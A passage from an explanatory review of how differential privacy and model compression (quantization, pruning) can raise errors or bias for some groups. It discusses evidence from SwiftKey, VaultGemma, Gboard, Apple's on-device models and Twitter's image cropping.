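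If the model makes too many additional errors for a group, the developer can first undo the changes that are easiest to reverse, for example by going back from 4 bits to 8 or pruning less. A smaller uncompressed model may also fit on the device. If private training causes most of the loss, the developer can try public pre-training or retune the private model. Raising ε may also help, but it weakens the privacy guarantee for the people in the data, so the developer should publish the new value. If none of this works, the developer can send uncertain cases to a larger model or a person, or decide not to release the model for that use.

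After any repair, the developer has to repeat the whole check, because a change at one stage can alter the errors the next stage causes. If the developer retrains with several seeds and picks the best model, that model also needs a final test on fresh data.

### Few experiments combine privacy and compression

SwiftKey's developers used both differential privacy and quantization, but they did not measure errors by demographic group or separate the effect of quantization. They did compare fine-tuning with and without privacy. With data from 1.9 million users, privacy lowered the score for predicting the next word from 17.05 to 16.31. With data from 6.8 million users and more public text, it lowered the score only from 17.27 to 17.17. This suggests that privacy lowers the score less when more people contribute data, which would put languages with few users at a disadvantage.

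The SwiftKey experiments also show how a sampling rule can favour some users. Some people had contributed about 67,000 sentences and others only 20. When the developers sampled in proportion to these amounts, a few heavy users dominated each batch, and results were very poor for most people. Allowing each person to appear only once per batch improved the average result, though the developers did not report how much it helped people who had contributed little.

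Their live test reports results by "age group", which appears to mean how long someone has used the keyboard, not how old they are. The share of typing that needed correction fell from 7.34% to 7.21% for the newest users and changed by at most 0.02 percentage points for everyone else. The old model had a different design and half the vocabulary, so these figures do not isolate the effect of privacy or quantization either.

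Two studies each cover part of the combination. *Tiny, always-on and fragile* (2022) examines small on-device models that detect spoken keywords. In its experiments, the audio sampling rate, the degree of pruning and the learning rate used during pruning could change the difference in performance between male and female speakers. These were laboratory models, and the study did not include differential privacy. *Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference* (2024) concerns a different kind of privacy, in which a server processes encrypted inputs. Replacing some of a network's nonlinear functions with linear ones makes this processing faster, but it reduced accuracy more for minority groups.

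There are theoretical reasons to expect private training and compression to compound each other's effects. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit experiment, the average gradient for the rare 8s was more than 100 times as long after private training as after ordinary training. Longer gradients raise Tran and colleagues' upper bound on the loss from pruning, so the bound's first term is more than 100 times as large for the private network's 8s. The actual loss may be smaller than the bound, and pruning can reduce accuracy less in a group that has already lost most of it. Testing a particular model directly would show whether the effects compound in it.

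### Social bias in VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start and released publicly. Its developers (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025) report an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not for each person. They found no sign that the model had memorised its training text, but it correctly answered only 11.2% of a set of trivia questions, compared with 39.8% for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. They published no results by group.

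*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) tested VaultGemma for social bias, but had no matched model without differential privacy to compare it with. Gemma 3 1B is the same size as VaultGemma but comes from a later generation, and Gemma 2 2B is from the same generation but has twice as many parameters.

The first tests measured which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability to, one that fits a stereotype or one that does not. A score of 50 means no overall preference, and a higher score means a preference for stereotypes.

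| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| StereoSet, filling in a word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| WinoBias, meaning decides who a pronoun refers to | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, grammar decides | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

VaultGemma had the lowest score on four of the five tests. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise weaken the associations a model learns between groups and stereotypes. However, on both StereoSet tests the two ordinary models differed more from each other than VaultGemma did from Gemma 3 1B, so model size or training data could explain VaultGemma's difference from Gemma 3 1B. The evidence is stronger on CrowS-Pairs and the first WinoBias test, where VaultGemma's scores were further from the others'. On the second WinoBias test, VaultGemma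 was as stereotyped as the others.

The advantage was inconsistent in text that the models wrote themselves. With one set of prompts, the average gap between men and women in how favourably the text portrayed them was 0.8 points for VaultGemma, 5.4 for Gemma 3 1B and 4.0 for Gemma 2 2B. With another set, the gap in how positive the text sounded was 2.2 points for VaultGemma and 0.4 for each of the others.

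Two further tests were too hard to be very informative. VaultGemma answered 31% to 36% of the clear BBQ questions correctly, about the same as guessing among three answers. Its bias score on the ambiguous questions was close to neutral, but a model that guessed would also score close to neutral. All three models also performed close to chance when predicting reoffending and credit risk from a few examples, so a small gap between the two groups on these tasks does not show how a more capable private model would treat them.

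### Privacy and false statements

The evidence on factual errors is stronger because part of it comes from a matched comparison. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without differential privacy. They then asked each version to write articles on topics from the training data. An automated checker split the generated articles into claims and compared them with the original Wikipedia articles. The table gives the average share of claims the checker accepted.

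| Topics | No privacy | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 37.7% | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Science | 56.1% | 53.6% | 53.5% |

The AI articles were mostly about things that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained, so the model had to learn them from the new data. Except for the loss on AI topics at ε = 16, the losses were statistically significant in every analysis. Human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. Among the better articles, the source supported 54% of claims without privacy and 32% at ε = 16. This comparison used only 15 topics, and the reviewers often disagreed with the automated checker about what the source supported.

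Ramesh and colleagues also tested VaultGemma, again without a matched model. On AI topics, the checker accepted 43.2% of its claims, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 49.4% for Gemma 2 2B. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2 XL (39.1%), which predates those articles. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma and scored 50.3%, but its larger size may explain part of the difference.

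A smaller experiment shows how often a private model may need to see a fact before learning it. The researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes through the data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it did not learn even the facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

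The study does not compare demographic groups, but its results suggest a risk for people and places that rarely appear in the training text, because a private model may generate false details about them instead of leaving them out. Perplexity would not reliably reveal the problem, because on many science topics the private model predicted the text better than the ordinary one but generated text with more false claims.

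Ramesh and colleagues also found that private fine-tuning spreads probability over more possible next words. Because compression changes less confident answers more easily, quantization should change more answers in a private model than in an ordinary one. VaultGemma's weights are public, so researchers could quantize it and related models and compare how many answers change in each.

### What Google reports about Gboard

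Google uses differential privacy to train the models that suggest and correct words in Gboard, its phone keyboard. It trains separate models for different combinations of language and region (*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, 2024), so its publications contain results by language and country. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports live tests that compared private models with the models they replaced. The privacy column gives ρ, another measure of privacy loss, and a smaller value again means stronger privacy. A ρ of 0.81 corresponds to an ε of about 8.9.

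| Model | Estimated devices | ρ | Change in accuracy | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, US | 13 million | 1.31 | +0.11% | neural network without DP |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 0.45 | +0.29% | neural network without DP |
| English, India | 7.7 million | 1.14 | +0.40% | neural network without DP |
| German, Germany | 3.2 million | 0.48 | +12.49% | older statistical model |
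| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 1.86 | +7.82% | older statistical model |

The first three rows show that a private model can match an ordinary one in daily use. But the private models were also pre-trained on public web text, which the earlier models may not have had, so these rows don't measure how much privacy alone worsens performance. The last two rows mainly show that neural networks are better than the old technology.

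Smaller populations get a weaker privacy guarantee because each phone has to take part in training more often, and every extra turn uses up more of the privacy budget. Each training round used at least 6,500 devices. With a million devices available, a phone can wait at most 153 rounds between turns, so it may take part up to about 20 times in 3,000 rounds. With 16.6 million devices, the wait can be more than 2,500 rounds, so two turns are enough. Google's white paper *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) likewise calls it a challenge to keep both quality and strong privacy for languages with few speakers.

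*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that, by February 2024, the guarantees for Gboard's models ranged from an ε of 0.994 to 13.69. The models with the strongest guarantees were for Portuguese in Brazil and for Spanish, trained on users from several Latin American countries. Ignoring δ, one person's data can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely at the lowest ε, and about 880,000 times as likely at the highest. Actual leakage is probably far smaller than these worst cases, but the guarantee users get still depends on how many other people share their language and region. Better algorithms can reduce the difference. A new one lowered ε for Spanish in Spain from 5.37 to 3.42 without using more devices in each round.

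These publications do not report errors by dialect, age, sex or disability within a language, so their averages could hide an increase in errors for a small group.

It has also become harder to measure how much private training worsens a model. Xu and Zhang (2025) state in *Synthetic and federated* that all Gboard production models trained on user data now have differential privacy, so a new model normally replaces another private one. In the latest live test, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) cut the privacy budget to a third of its previous value without slowing people's typing or making them change more words. The test had 3.5 million devices in each arm, enough to examine fairly small groups, but the published results cover only the whole population.

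Daly and colleagues did discover which devices had been missing from the training data. Under the old system, phones took part when they were charging, on Wi-Fi and available at the right moment. For one Japanese model, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but could not finish it. Devices that were available more often, or when few others were, had a better chance of being chosen.

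The new system collects encrypted data first and trains on a server later. It used data from 17.8 million devices and gave each an equal part in training. If people who share a charger or have unreliable Wi-Fi also type differently, the old way of selecting devices would have underrepresented their typing, though the researchers did not test this. Comparing errors between frequently and rarely available devices would be a useful check and would need no demographic labels.

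### Apple's compressed models

Apple (2025) compressed the language model on its phones to 2 bits per weight. It rounded the weights during training so that the model could adapt to the rounding, a method called quantization-aware training, and then trained small additional components to recover lost quality. The model's score still fell by about 4.6% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, but rose by 1.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The larger server model, compressed to about 3.6 bits per weight, lost 2.7% on MGSM and 2.3% on MMLU.

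The larger loss on the multilingual test, MGSM, could mean that compression harmed some languages more than others, but it could equally mean that compression harmed the model's mathematical ability. Apple gives only one figure for MGSM. Publishing the score for each language before and after compression would show whether the losses differed between languages.

Apple also asked people to judge the compressed model's answers for three groups: users of American English, users of other varieties of English, and users of eight other languages combined. A separate technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), lists evaluation by region among the company's safeguards. The published comparisons are between Apple's compressed model and other companies' models, so they help a customer choose between products but cannot show how much compression worsened the answers for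 any group.

The same applies to Apple's next generation of models. Reviewers preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model to its predecessor on 45.6% of prompts and the older one on 23.3%. Apple presents results for four groups of languages. It says quantization-aware training maintained high accuracy but gives no figures for the accuracy lost. A new model can outperform its predecessor in every language even if compression reduced its accuracy much more in some languages than in others.

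### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter is a clearer case of developers tracing a disparity in their own product to a design choice. Its app used a neural network to predict which part of a photograph would attract attention, then cropped the preview around the highest-scoring point. In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra of Twitter tested the system by joining photographs of two people and checking which person the crop favoured. The crops departed from equal treatment by 8% in favour of women and by 4% in favour of white people. Among women, the difference was 7% in favour of white women.

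Twitter's cropping rule always chose the highest score, so if one face scored 0.90 and another 0.89, the preview would show the first every time. Retraining the network might have narrowed the difference in scores, but the rule would still have selected only one face. Twitter stopped cropping standard photographs automatically in its phone apps and gave users more control over how their pictures appeared.

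The 2021 study did not test differential privacy, compression or the learning rate. Twitter's engineers had used distillation and pruning in 2018 to make the cropping network faster, but the study did not compare it with an uncompressed version. The study therefore provides evidence about the decision rule but does not show whether compression added to the disparity.

### Why harm is hard to trace

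None of the studies of VaultGemma, Gboard, SwiftKey, Apple's models or Twitter's cropping found that differential privacy, compression or a learning rate had harmed a real person. This is weak evidence that no such harm has happened, because hardly any of the studies were designed to detect it.

A person who receives a wrong answer cannot tell which design choice caused it. In the earlier worked comparison, compression caused only 14 of the minority's 40 errors, and only someone with both the compressed and uncompressed models could tell which 14.

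Outsiders rarely have both a compressed or private model and a matched version without that treatment. Apple ships only the compressed version of its model, and Google ships only the private version of VaultGemma. When a model's weights are public, researchers can compress it themselves, which is why so much of the evidence on quantization comes from open language models. They cannot remove differential privacy or change the learning rate without training the model again. VaultGemma's training used 2,048 specialised chips, so training a matched version without privacy is beyond most university budgets.

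The companies can compare versions much more easily than outsiders can, because they already have the earlier versions and can run old and new on the same inputs, even if they know nothing about their users beyond language and region. If they published error rates for each group before and after every change, outsiders could see which groups' errors had risen, and by how much, without access to the models or the private data.
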